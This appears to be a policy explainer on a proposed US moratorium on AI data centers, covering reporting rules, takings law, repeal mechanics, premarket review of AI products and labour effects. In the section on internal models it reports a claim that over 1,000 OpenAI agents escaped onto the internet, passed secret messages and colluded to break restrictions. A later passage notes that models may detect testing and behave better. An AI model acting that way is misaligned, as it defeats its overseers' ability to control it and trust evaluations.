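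The first reports would probably be late or lack detail, because the bill doesn't waive the approval requirement in the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions. Getting approval usually takes months and includes two rounds of public comment.

Companies might also sue. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners. The agency halted the survey after two mining companies sued, calling it rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

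The subsidy certification applies to every AI data center, including those that opened years ago, and many of them have had tax breaks from a state or county. If a tax break counts as a subsidy, which the bill doesn't define, their owners couldn't truthfully certify that they had used none. The conditions for lifting the moratorium are narrower, because they would rule out subsidies only for sites that companies build or upgrade after it ends.

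The bill doesn't specify what happens when a site can't provide the certification. The Secretary could perhaps list the sites that failed to provide one, which may be what the sponsors intended, but as written the report "shall include" a certification for each site. Disclosing the subsidies each site has received would be feasible and would give the public more information.

The reporting duty has no end date, so quarterly reports would continue even if a later law ended the moratorium, unless Congress also repealed the duty.

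### What the government already collects

Federal data on data centers was improving in 2026 without the bill. On March 25, the day Sanders introduced it, the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers, but also published a letter in which the EIA said it planned a mandatory national survey.

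The EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. It would go annually to data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, and the agency expects about 1,400 responses, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The notice doesn't make clear whether answering would be mandatory, despite the agency's earlier letter. The EIA would publish only aggregate figures, so residents couldn't use them to look up a nearby data center.

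Four days later Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a package meant to speed up energy and infrastructure projects, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). Utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). Federal energy regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to register customers drawing 50 MW or more as large loads, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒.

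A bill from Eugene Vindman, a Democratic representative from Virginia, would require reports closer to those that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want. His Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose their ownership, energy and water use, and any nondisclosure agreements between a site's owners and public officials. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading information could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards (2026) in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*.

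| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who supplies the data | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium bill | In committee | The Energy Secretary has to obtain it | Eleven items for each AI data center, every quarter |
| Form EIA-872 | Open for comment until January 26, 2027 | Data centers of 1 MW or more | Aggregate energy statistics, every year |
| BAAJA | Approved by Congress | Utilities | Electricity sales to data centers |
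| Data Center Oversight Act | Introduced in late October | Data center operators | Ownership, energy, water and costs |

The EIA's survey and BAAJA will probably fill much of the gap on electricity. Neither appears to cover noise, wages, cooling chemicals or subsidies, so the moratorium bill's reports would add the most on those subjects.

### Would the government have to pay?

Developers would almost certainly challenge the moratorium in court, mainly under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The government can take property by physically occupying it, as when it builds a highway across a farm. The Colorado Municipal League's *Constitutional limits on moratoria* explains that a regulation can also count as a taking if it reduces the property's value too much.

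Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that permanently destroys all economic value in a piece of land is nearly always a taking. For lesser losses, courts apply the Court's test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action, and owners usually lose.

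A developer would argue that a halt with no end date is a permanent ban in practice. The government's best reply is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped development around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a land-use plan, and the owners claimed that temporarily losing all use of their land was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court rejected that claim and held that judges must consider the property's whole life, including its value once the ban lifts, and decide each case on its facts. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* gives the same advice to local governments considering data center moratoriums and cautions that even a temporary ban could in theory require compensation.

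*Tahoe-Sierra* helps the government less than it might seem to, because the Lake Tahoe agency was writing the plan that would end the freeze. The moratorium bill leaves that job to future Congresses and sets no deadline, although Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the ban "temporary." The court also suggested that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve special skepticism, but declined to make that a rule.

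The government's second answer is that the bill would still let an owner use the land for a warehouse, a factory or an ordinary data center, or sell it to someone who would. Most sites would therefore keep some value, so *Lucas* wouldn't apply even if the moratorium were permanent. This seems enough to defeat most claims over empty land.

Owners of half-built projects, by contrast, would have a serious claim under *Penn Central*. They would have spent heavily under valid permits, often with a tenant already signed, and a building with liquid cooling and hundreds of megawatts of power equipment is worth far less as a warehouse. Exempting projects already under construction would remove most of this legal risk, but with 66 GW in the pipeline, it would also eliminate much of the moratorium's effect for the first couple of years.

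Lawsuits against local moratoriums have so far settled little of this. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a developer's $100 million takings-based claim in Hill County, Texas. WilmerHale reports that the county repealed its moratorium two weeks after adopting it and that the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. The developer had argued in part that Texas counties generally lack zoning power, an objection that does not apply to Congress.

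A suit in Chatham County, North Carolina, is closer to the situation of a half-built project. The developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed that its zoning allowed the project. It claims vested rights, which protect owners who have invested in reliance on a permit, but those rights come from state law and a federal statute could override them. Several other theories on WilmerHale's list, including the rule against impairing contracts and the dormant commerce clause, apply only to states and localities, so they would not help a developer challenge an act of Congress.

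Even a successful takings claim probably wouldn't restart construction. Owners normally bring large claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money. A developer who won there would receive money for its loss, but the moratorium would stay in force.

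## How would the moratorium end?

Only Congress, not the president or the Secretary of Energy, could end the moratorium. Section 3(b) of the U.S. Senate text keeps the moratorium in effect until Congress has enacted one or more laws that "ensure" all the conditions for lifting it are met. One of those laws must also include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium."

The laws would have to ensure that:

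1. the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
2. policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing workers;
3. the American people share in the wealth that big technology companies generate;
4. new or upgraded AI data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills;
5. they don't worsen climate change or harm the environment;
6. the communities they would affect can approve or reject them;
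7. they get no government subsidies; and
8. they create union jobs with strong labor standards.

The policies on jobs and wealth are a minimum, and Congress might have to do more, because the bill introduces them with "including by" under a broader requirement that the economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers. The conditions on data centers cover only sites that companies build or upgrade after the moratorium ends.

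The bill gives a complete list of what the legislation must contain, but in the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, the legislation "must include, but is not limited to" the listed items. The summary also puts the Energy Department's data reports among these items. That probably explains why *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts reporting requirements among the things Congress would have to pass before construction could resume. In the bill, the reports are a separate duty that begins when the moratorium does.

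Congress could meet the conditions in several laws passed years apart. Regulations, executive orders and corporate promises wouldn't be enough by themselves. For example, Noor reported that technology executives at the White House pledged in March 2026 to shield Americans from rate increases tied to their data centers. Even if every company kept that pledge, the condition on utility bills would still require a law.

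### Four possible endings

Suppose the moratorium became law in 2027 and Congress took up the question of ending it in 2029.

If Congress passed a package that met every condition and included a termination clause, construction could restart as soon as the clause took effect. The bill requires Congress to enact the laws but doesn't require them to be working first, so construction could resume before the agency reviewing AI products had any staff. If a later Congress repealed the package, the moratorium probably wouldn't come back. An 1871 federal statute provides that repealing a repeal doesn't revive the original law unless Congress expressly says so, according to *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog.

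Congress might instead meet every condition but leave out the termination clause, perhaps because the two chambers couldn't agree on a date. The moratorium would then continue under the bill's wording. A developer could argue that Congress, having met the conditions, must have meant to end it. Courts are wary of such arguments, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that Congress must be "very clear" if it intends to repeal an existing law. The two laws could also operate together, since Congress can set standards for future data centers while still banning their construction.

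The developer would have a much stronger case if Congress plainly assumed in the new law that construction would resume. For example, if the law required an agency to start issuing building permits for AI data centers on January 1, 2030, nobody could use those permits while the moratorium lasted, so a court might well conclude that the laws conflicted and follow the newer one.

In a third case, Congress passes a law on electricity bills, ignores the other conditions and adds a sentence ending the moratorium. Section 3(b) wouldn't allow this, but the moratorium would end anyway, because the newer act of Congress would override the older one. But if the sentence ended the moratorium "when Congress has satisfied section 3(b)(1)", it would make the old conditions part of the new law, and construction would stay frozen.

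Even more simply, Congress could repeal the whole act in one line, without passing any AI safety law, and construction could resume at once. Repeal would also end the quarterly reports and the export ban, which would both remain in force under an ordinary termination clause.

### Why a later Congress could ignore the conditions

One Congress can't bind the next. The Supreme Court stated the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) and restated it in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about prison sentences for selling crack cocaine. Under another part of the 1871 statute, reducing the penalty for a crime doesn't help people who have already committed it "unless the repealing Act shall so expressly provide." Congress reduced the penalties for crack in 2010 without expressly providing for this. Edward Dorsey had sold 5.5 grams in 2008. In September 2010, a month after the new law took effect,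 a judge sentenced him to the old ten-year minimum.

Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the new penalties applied. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that an old law "cannot bind a later Congress," because the later Congress can repeal it, change it or make an exception to it. The old law's requirement of express words therefore couldn't stop Congress from changing the penalties by clear implication. The four dissenters thought the 2010 law wasn't clear enough, but agreed that such requirements can't bind a later Congress.

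Section 3(b) requires the later laws to achieve specific results as well as to use express words. Both requirements fail under the same principle. If a future Congress clearly decided to let construction resume, a court would have no basis for holding it to a list that an earlier Congress wrote.

The termination clause would still affect how judges read an unclear law. In *Dorsey*, the majority treated the 1871 statute as a background principle and looked for the "plain import" or "fair implication" of the newer law. Lower courts disagree about how much weight to give such provisions. A 2009 law required any later statute that kept government records secret to cite a specific section of the Freedom of Information Act. Congress then renewed a restriction on releasing gun-tracing data without including the citation. In December 2020, as Notice & Comment recounts, the federal appeals court for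 the Ninth Circuit held that the restriction didn't qualify, and within weeks the Second Circuit held that it did. A law that met all the conditions for lifting the moratorium but lacked a termination clause could divide judges similarly.

Spending bills are an even less reliable way to lift the moratorium. The Ninth Circuit cited the Supreme Court's "especially strong" reluctance to find that a spending provision has implicitly repealed another law. If Congress funded a 60 MW supercomputer for a national laboratory without mentioning the moratorium, the laboratory probably couldn't build it. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam to protect an endangered fish, even though Congress had kept funding the dam. Congress exempted the dam by name the following year, and it could exempt a single data center the same way.

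A later Congress could legally repeal the moratorium before the conditions for lifting it were met, but the conditions would make repeal harder to defend politically. Members who voted for it would have to justify restarting construction without the protections Congress had earlier demanded, which could be embarrassing, especially in districts where data centers are unpopular.

### What would it mean to "ensure" the conditions?

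Congress can meet some of the conditions through legislation alone, for example by forbidding subsidies or giving communities a vote. Other conditions require results, such as no increase in anyone's electricity bill, that depend on things Congress doesn't control, such as fuel prices, the weather and state regulators. Congress can order companies to deliver those results and punish them if they fail, but it can't guarantee that they will succeed.

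Laws also vary in how much they guarantee. In 2026 the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers cover the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Regulators could still reject the idea, so the bill wouldn't guarantee anything about household electricity costs. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes a stronger proposal by Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, which would have made technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centers need. Even that might not be enough, because a large new customer can raise the market price of electricity for everyone while paying all its own costs.

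If "ensure" means "guarantee," no law could satisfy the conditions on customers' bills and climate. A court would probably read the word less strictly, because judges usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute impossible to carry out. Under that reading, a law would ensure a result if it required that result and included a serious means of enforcement, such as refunds for customers whose bills rise. The condition on job displacement is easier to meet because it requires "policies" to prevent displacement, which Congress could adopt whether or not they worked.

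The bill doesn't name anyone to decide whether Congress has met the conditions. The Secretary of Energy could collect information about the moratorium but would have no power to certify that it should end. In practice, Congress would decide by including or omitting a termination clause.

This makes the meaning of "ensure" much less important in court than it might seem. Suppose a developer resumed work, the Justice Department sued, and the developer argued that the moratorium had lapsed. The judge would look for a termination clause. If Congress had enacted one, the moratorium would be over even if the new laws fell short of the conditions. If it hadn't, and no later law clearly implied that construction could resume, the developer would lose even if the new laws met the conditions. The judge would have to interpret "ensure" only if the termination clause itself depended on the old conditions.

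If an environmental group sued to revive the moratorium because electricity bills had risen, it would also lose, since the termination clause would override section 3(b). A court could not order Congress to pass a missing law or clause.

### Is it a permanent ban?

Critics object that the conditions are so demanding that the moratorium would be permanent in practice. Axios' *Sanders and AOC unveil data center moratorium bill* made the milder point that projects could be on hold for years because Congress was far from passing any AI legislation, let alone anything the sponsors would consider strong. Congress would also have to settle long-standing disputes over wealth, climate and unions before construction could resume.

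The views of some of the bill's supporters strengthen the objection. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch welcomed the bill in March but told Noor that it had "yet to be determined if – not how –" the industry could ever operate safely enough. People who share that view might be content with a moratorium that never ended.

The sponsors reply that the ban is temporary. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls it "a reasonable pause," and the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez calls it "a temporary prohibition." They want the pause to give Congress time to write AI laws. It would also give Congress a reason to act, and give companies that now lobby against such laws a reason to negotiate.

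The objection is legally wrong, because Congress could always pass a one-line repeal, but it is stronger as a prediction. People who want to regulate AI now have to find the votes, whereas under the moratorium people who want to build data centers would have to. A House majority, a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto could each keep the ban in place, even if most members of Congress wanted to end it.

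Companies would want construction to resume, but that incentive may not produce the laws that the sponsors want. A repeal would also let construction resume, and it would cost companies much less than eight new sets of rules. The sponsors' allies would need enough votes to block a repeal and then enough to pass their own package, which is harder. Congress tried a similar approach in 2011. To push a committee toward a budget deal, it scheduled automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked. The committee failed, the cuts began in 2013, and later Congresses repeatedly loosened them without reaching the intended deal.

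### Moratoriums with an end date

New York's pause will last "up to a year" while the state writes rules, according to ABC7's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The state's task is also narrower. Officials are studying data centers' effects on the electric grid, water, air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). They don't have to work out how to share the wealth from AI before developers can apply for permits again.

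Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has proposed a statewide moratorium for Georgia that would end differently. Newsweek reported that it would lift only for projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, cause air, water or noise pollution, or involve nondisclosure agreements and sweetheart deals. A developer could therefore qualify by improving its own project. Somebody would have to judge each application, so the plan resembles a strict permit system more than a freeze. The federal bill's conditions on AI products and workers wouldn't fit this plan, because no single data center could meet them.

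| Moratorium | What would end it | What happens if officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | A later act of Congress | The ban continues everywhere |
| New York's order | The end of its term, at most a year | The pause expires |
| Warnock's proposal for Georgia | A project meeting the conditions | Projects without approval stay blocked |

A ban with a fixed end date can still last a long time. In 1998, Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. But each extension needed a vote, so supporters had to keep making their case.

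The sponsors could add a similar limit, such as having the moratorium expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. That would answer most of the objection that the moratorium could become a permanent ban, but weaken the pressure on the industry. Large data centers take years to plan and build, so a company that knew when the moratorium would expire could buy land and order equipment while it waited.

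## What government review of AI products does the bill call for?

The first condition for lifting the moratorium, in section 3(b)(1)(A) of the U.S. Senate text, is that later laws must ensure that federal officials "review and approve" AI products before companies release them. The review is meant to ensure that the products are "safe and effective" and don't threaten the health and well-being of working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity."

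This kind of approval, which a company needs before it can release a product, is called premarket review. The United States requires it for drugs, aircraft designs and many medical devices, but not for most software. In its March announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also promised that AI would be "safe and effective", but it described this only as preventing executives from releasing harmful products and didn't mention that the government would have to approve them.

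### How drug approval works

"Safe and effective" is the standard in US drug law. Since 1938 companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Because the burden of proof is on the company, a drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful.

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, and it must give the FDA a chance to object before testing the drug on people. It then normally runs three phases of human trials. The first checks safety in a few dozen people, the second looks for a benefit and the right dose in up to several hundred patients, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands. The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. Amodei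 wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. The trials take up most of that time, since the FDA usually reviews the results in about a year.

The FDA can judge a drug safe even if it causes some harm, because it weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. For example, it approves chemotherapy drugs that would be unacceptable as headache pills. After approval, the company has to report serious side effects, and the FDA can order more studies, require new warnings or withdraw the drug.

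This standard doesn't suit AI well because a chatbot may have thousands of uses, whereas a drug has a stated one. The same model can write software, help with homework and keep a lonely person company, and it may be good at one of these and dangerous at another. For some uses, such as writing jokes, it is also unclear what "effective" would mean.

The bill's other criteria are even harder to test. No trial can measure a threat to the future of humanity the way it can count heart attacks among patients, so reviewers would need indirect evidence, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or get around its own restrictions. The criterion about working families could also block useful products. Accounting software that works well enough to replace bookkeepers arguably threatens their well-being, and the bill doesn't mention weighing that harm against the benefits.

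### What Congress would have to decide

The condition is one clause long, so a later law would have to supply nearly all the details.

Congress would first have to define an "artificial intelligence product." As with the AI-use test, the bill leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined, so the term could cover only the large models that a few companies train, or also phone cameras and lane-keeping systems in cars. A tutoring app that a small company builds on a government-approved model might or might not need a separate review. The broad reading is at least plausible because the condition sets no minimum size.

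Updates raise a similar problem. Developers revise their models often and can change a chatbot's behavior overnight by rewriting its instructions. Requiring approval for every change would be unworkable, but exempting updates would let a company get a weak model approved and then improve it until it was dangerous. Since 2022, medical device law has offered a partial solution by letting a company get a plan for future changes approved and then make those changes without reapplying. That works better for a tool that reads X-rays than for a general model, whose developer may not know what the next version will be able to do.

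Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and once thousands of people have copied it, nobody can recall it the way the FDA can pull a drug from pharmacies. This is a good argument for reviewing such models especially carefully before release. But Congress would also have to decide whether somebody who strips out a model's safeguards and reposts it has released a new product, and what to do about models that foreign companies post online. Developers could also object on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but it is unsettled whether it also protects a model's weights, which are long lists of numbers.

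The bill would not require review of products already on the market, because the condition applies only "before those products are released." Congress could require that review too, as it did in 1962, when it had the FDA reexamine drugs the agency had approved on safety alone.

The law would also need to name an agency and say who does the testing. The condition makes the government responsible for approval but doesn't put the burden of proof on the company. It seems to rule out approval by default, since an agency that misses a deadline hasn't "approved" anything. Until 1962, by contrast, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

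### Models that stay inside the company

The review condition wouldn't apply until a company wanted to release a model. Before then, the company could train a model more powerful than anything on sale and use it internally for months, without any review, to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Drug law applies earlier, since the FDA can stop a trial before any volunteer takes the drug.

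A rule about releases leaves a serious gap, given Sanders's own concerns. In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, described how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The rule wouldn't have covered those agents unless OpenAI had also wanted to sell the model behind them.

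Congress could close the gap by treating internal use as a release or regulating it separately, but the condition doesn't require either.

### What the law required in December 2026

No federal law required approval of AI models in general. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework. Developers of certain advanced models could give the government access for up to 30 days before release so it could review cybersecurity and other national security risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order states that it does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted this as rejecting an "FDA for AI," but noted that the order also sets up a government benchmark that a mandatory system would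 need.

Ten days later, the administration placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use either model (Bloomberg Government, *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government had wanted this outcome and had in effect created a licensing regime. The models came back on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

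The legal basis for the controls was shaky. A Harvard Law Review essay called the export rules a "strained fit," partly because the Commerce Department had itself said that potential access to a model's future outputs doesn't count as releasing those outputs. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

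The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the order and the controls together as "de facto licensing." That seems a fair description of the government's power over the most advanced models, but it still falls far short of what the bill requires. The order addresses national security rather than privacy, civil rights or working families, and it covers only models at least as advanced as any available.

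California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest among the states. Amodei described their laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws makes a developer wait for government approval. But California requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, a subject the bill's condition does not cover.

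### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI systems six months before Sanders introduced the moratorium bill. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The act would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program that tests these systems for dangerous behavior.

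Developers that didn't comply couldn't deploy their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. But they would mainly have to take part in the program and hand over information, such as details of a model's training and architecture. A developer that cooperated could apparently release a model even if it did badly in the tests. If so, the bill would provide for review but not approval, and would meet only half of the moratorium bill's condition.

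### Amodei's proposal

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block AI models that posed unacceptable risks, though his plan covers fewer harms than the bill. It would require independent testing of models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He suggested that either a public agency or government-authorized private firms could do the testing, and compared the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft.

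In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added measures that would apply inside companies. He wants outside evaluators to work in AI labs with access like an employee's, and he wants a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. He proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one, while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*.

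Amodei's plan is stricter than the moratorium bill's condition on internal use but much narrower on everything else, since his four tests don't cover privacy, civil rights or jobs. He considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

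### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The best indication of the kind of review Sanders has in mind is a later bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty."

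The act would also pause work on less powerful but still advanced systems, those trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

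The computing threshold is fairly low. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 14 MW, less than the 20 MW in the moratorium bill's hardware test.

Even so, the act would probably not satisfy the moratorium bill's first condition if "artificial intelligence products" has its ordinary meaning. An employer's résumé-screening software can threaten civil rights by discriminating against applicants while using only a tiny fraction of that computing. To lift the moratorium on its own terms, Congress would also need to cover such products and pass the termination clause.

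According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the act would bar anyone from developing or deploying, even internally, a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI," so Reason argues that the act would outlaw models already in use. This is a strong objection to the drafting. If leading models are illegal because of what they can do, the new department has little left to approve.

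The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the act, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

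### Would approval make AI safer?

The argument for premarket review is that a company collects the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry," Roll Call reported. Opponents can answer that courts already make companies pay for harm they cause, without delaying harmless products. But a lawsuit is little use when the damage is more than the company could pay for, or when nobody can trace it to a particular model. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

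Review would delay releases, and a review lasting seven years, or even one, would be absurd for models that their developers replace within months. Supporters can reply that drug trials are slow because the human body takes time to respond, whereas testers can put a model through thousands of tasks in a day. The 30 days in Trump's order may be enough for a handful of frontier models, but it wouldn't be if every app with an AI feature needed approval, since the FDA, with thousands of staff, approves only around 50 entirely new drugs a year.

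Approval could also entrench the largest companies. If it cost $5 million per product, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a startup with $2 million in the bank would have to close or sell itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A computing threshold largely avoids this problem, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to have it tested. The moratorium bill's condition has no threshold, so the objection applies more strongly to the bill than to Amodei's plan.

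The tests may be the weakest part of the review. An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which a drug can't do. Testers can also miss abilities that users discover later, and official approval might make people trust a model more than they should. Supporters can point out that drug trials miss things too. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Imperfect tests would still stop some dangerous products, provided that the government kept monitoring products after release, which the bill's condition doesn't require.

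Officials could also use approval to punish companies they dislike. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic "standardless" and noted that the company was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. This risk can be an argument for a statute as much as against one, because Congress could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which the June controls lacked. A law that merely repeated the bill's wording would include none of these, and a phrase as broad as "the future of humanity" would give officials wide latitude to block a product.

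## What does the bill require for workers?

Two of the conditions for lifting the moratorium are about workers. Section 3(b)(1)(B) covers the whole economy, and section 3(b)(1)(C)(v) covers jobs at future data centers.

### Displacement and wealth

The economy-wide condition in the U.S. Senate text calls for AI's gains to benefit workers, "not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies." It does not specify a tax, fund or agency to prevent job displacement or share those companies' wealth with the public.

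On an ordinary reading, "prevent" would exclude unemployment benefits and most retraining, because they help people who have already lost a job. A rule that kept people in their jobs would count. For example, the Teamsters union wants to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless they carry a human "safety operator," according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). That would preserve a job in every vehicle, whether or not it made anyone safer.

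The clause on displacement mentions only AI, although the condition that contains it also mentions robotics. It's therefore unclear whether Congress would have to address job displacement caused by a warehouse robot that follows a fixed program.

Congress could satisfy the wealth clause more easily, because the bill sets no amount. A developer's lawyers might argue that the corporate income tax already shares the companies' wealth. A court would probably want something new, but a modest levy might be enough. The bill also doesn't define "Big Tech," so the term could cover only older companies such as Google and Amazon, or also OpenAI and Anthropic.

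### Is AI displacing workers?

In October 2025, Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The estimated losses included 89% of fast food and counter jobs and 40% of registered nursing jobs.

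The staff admitted that nobody knows what will happen and that the estimate has all of ChatGPT's limitations. Even a perfect list of tasks that AI could do wouldn't predict job losses, because a nurse who no longer has to write up notes may see more patients instead.

Studies of actual employment have found much smaller effects so far. The most worrying is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, which analyzed payroll records for millions of American workers. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. This estimate controls for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a bad year for the employer. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or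 grew.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' pay or hours in Denmark, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, all in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Research by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution likewise found little disruption across the US economy since ChatGPT's release, according to Particle News.

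In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. But they found tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

These findings are compatible, since a drop in hiring for a few entry-level occupations could easily not show up in a national average. They don't support anything like 100 million lost jobs. But they are weak evidence about the next few years, because most of the data predate 2026 and AI has improved a great deal since.

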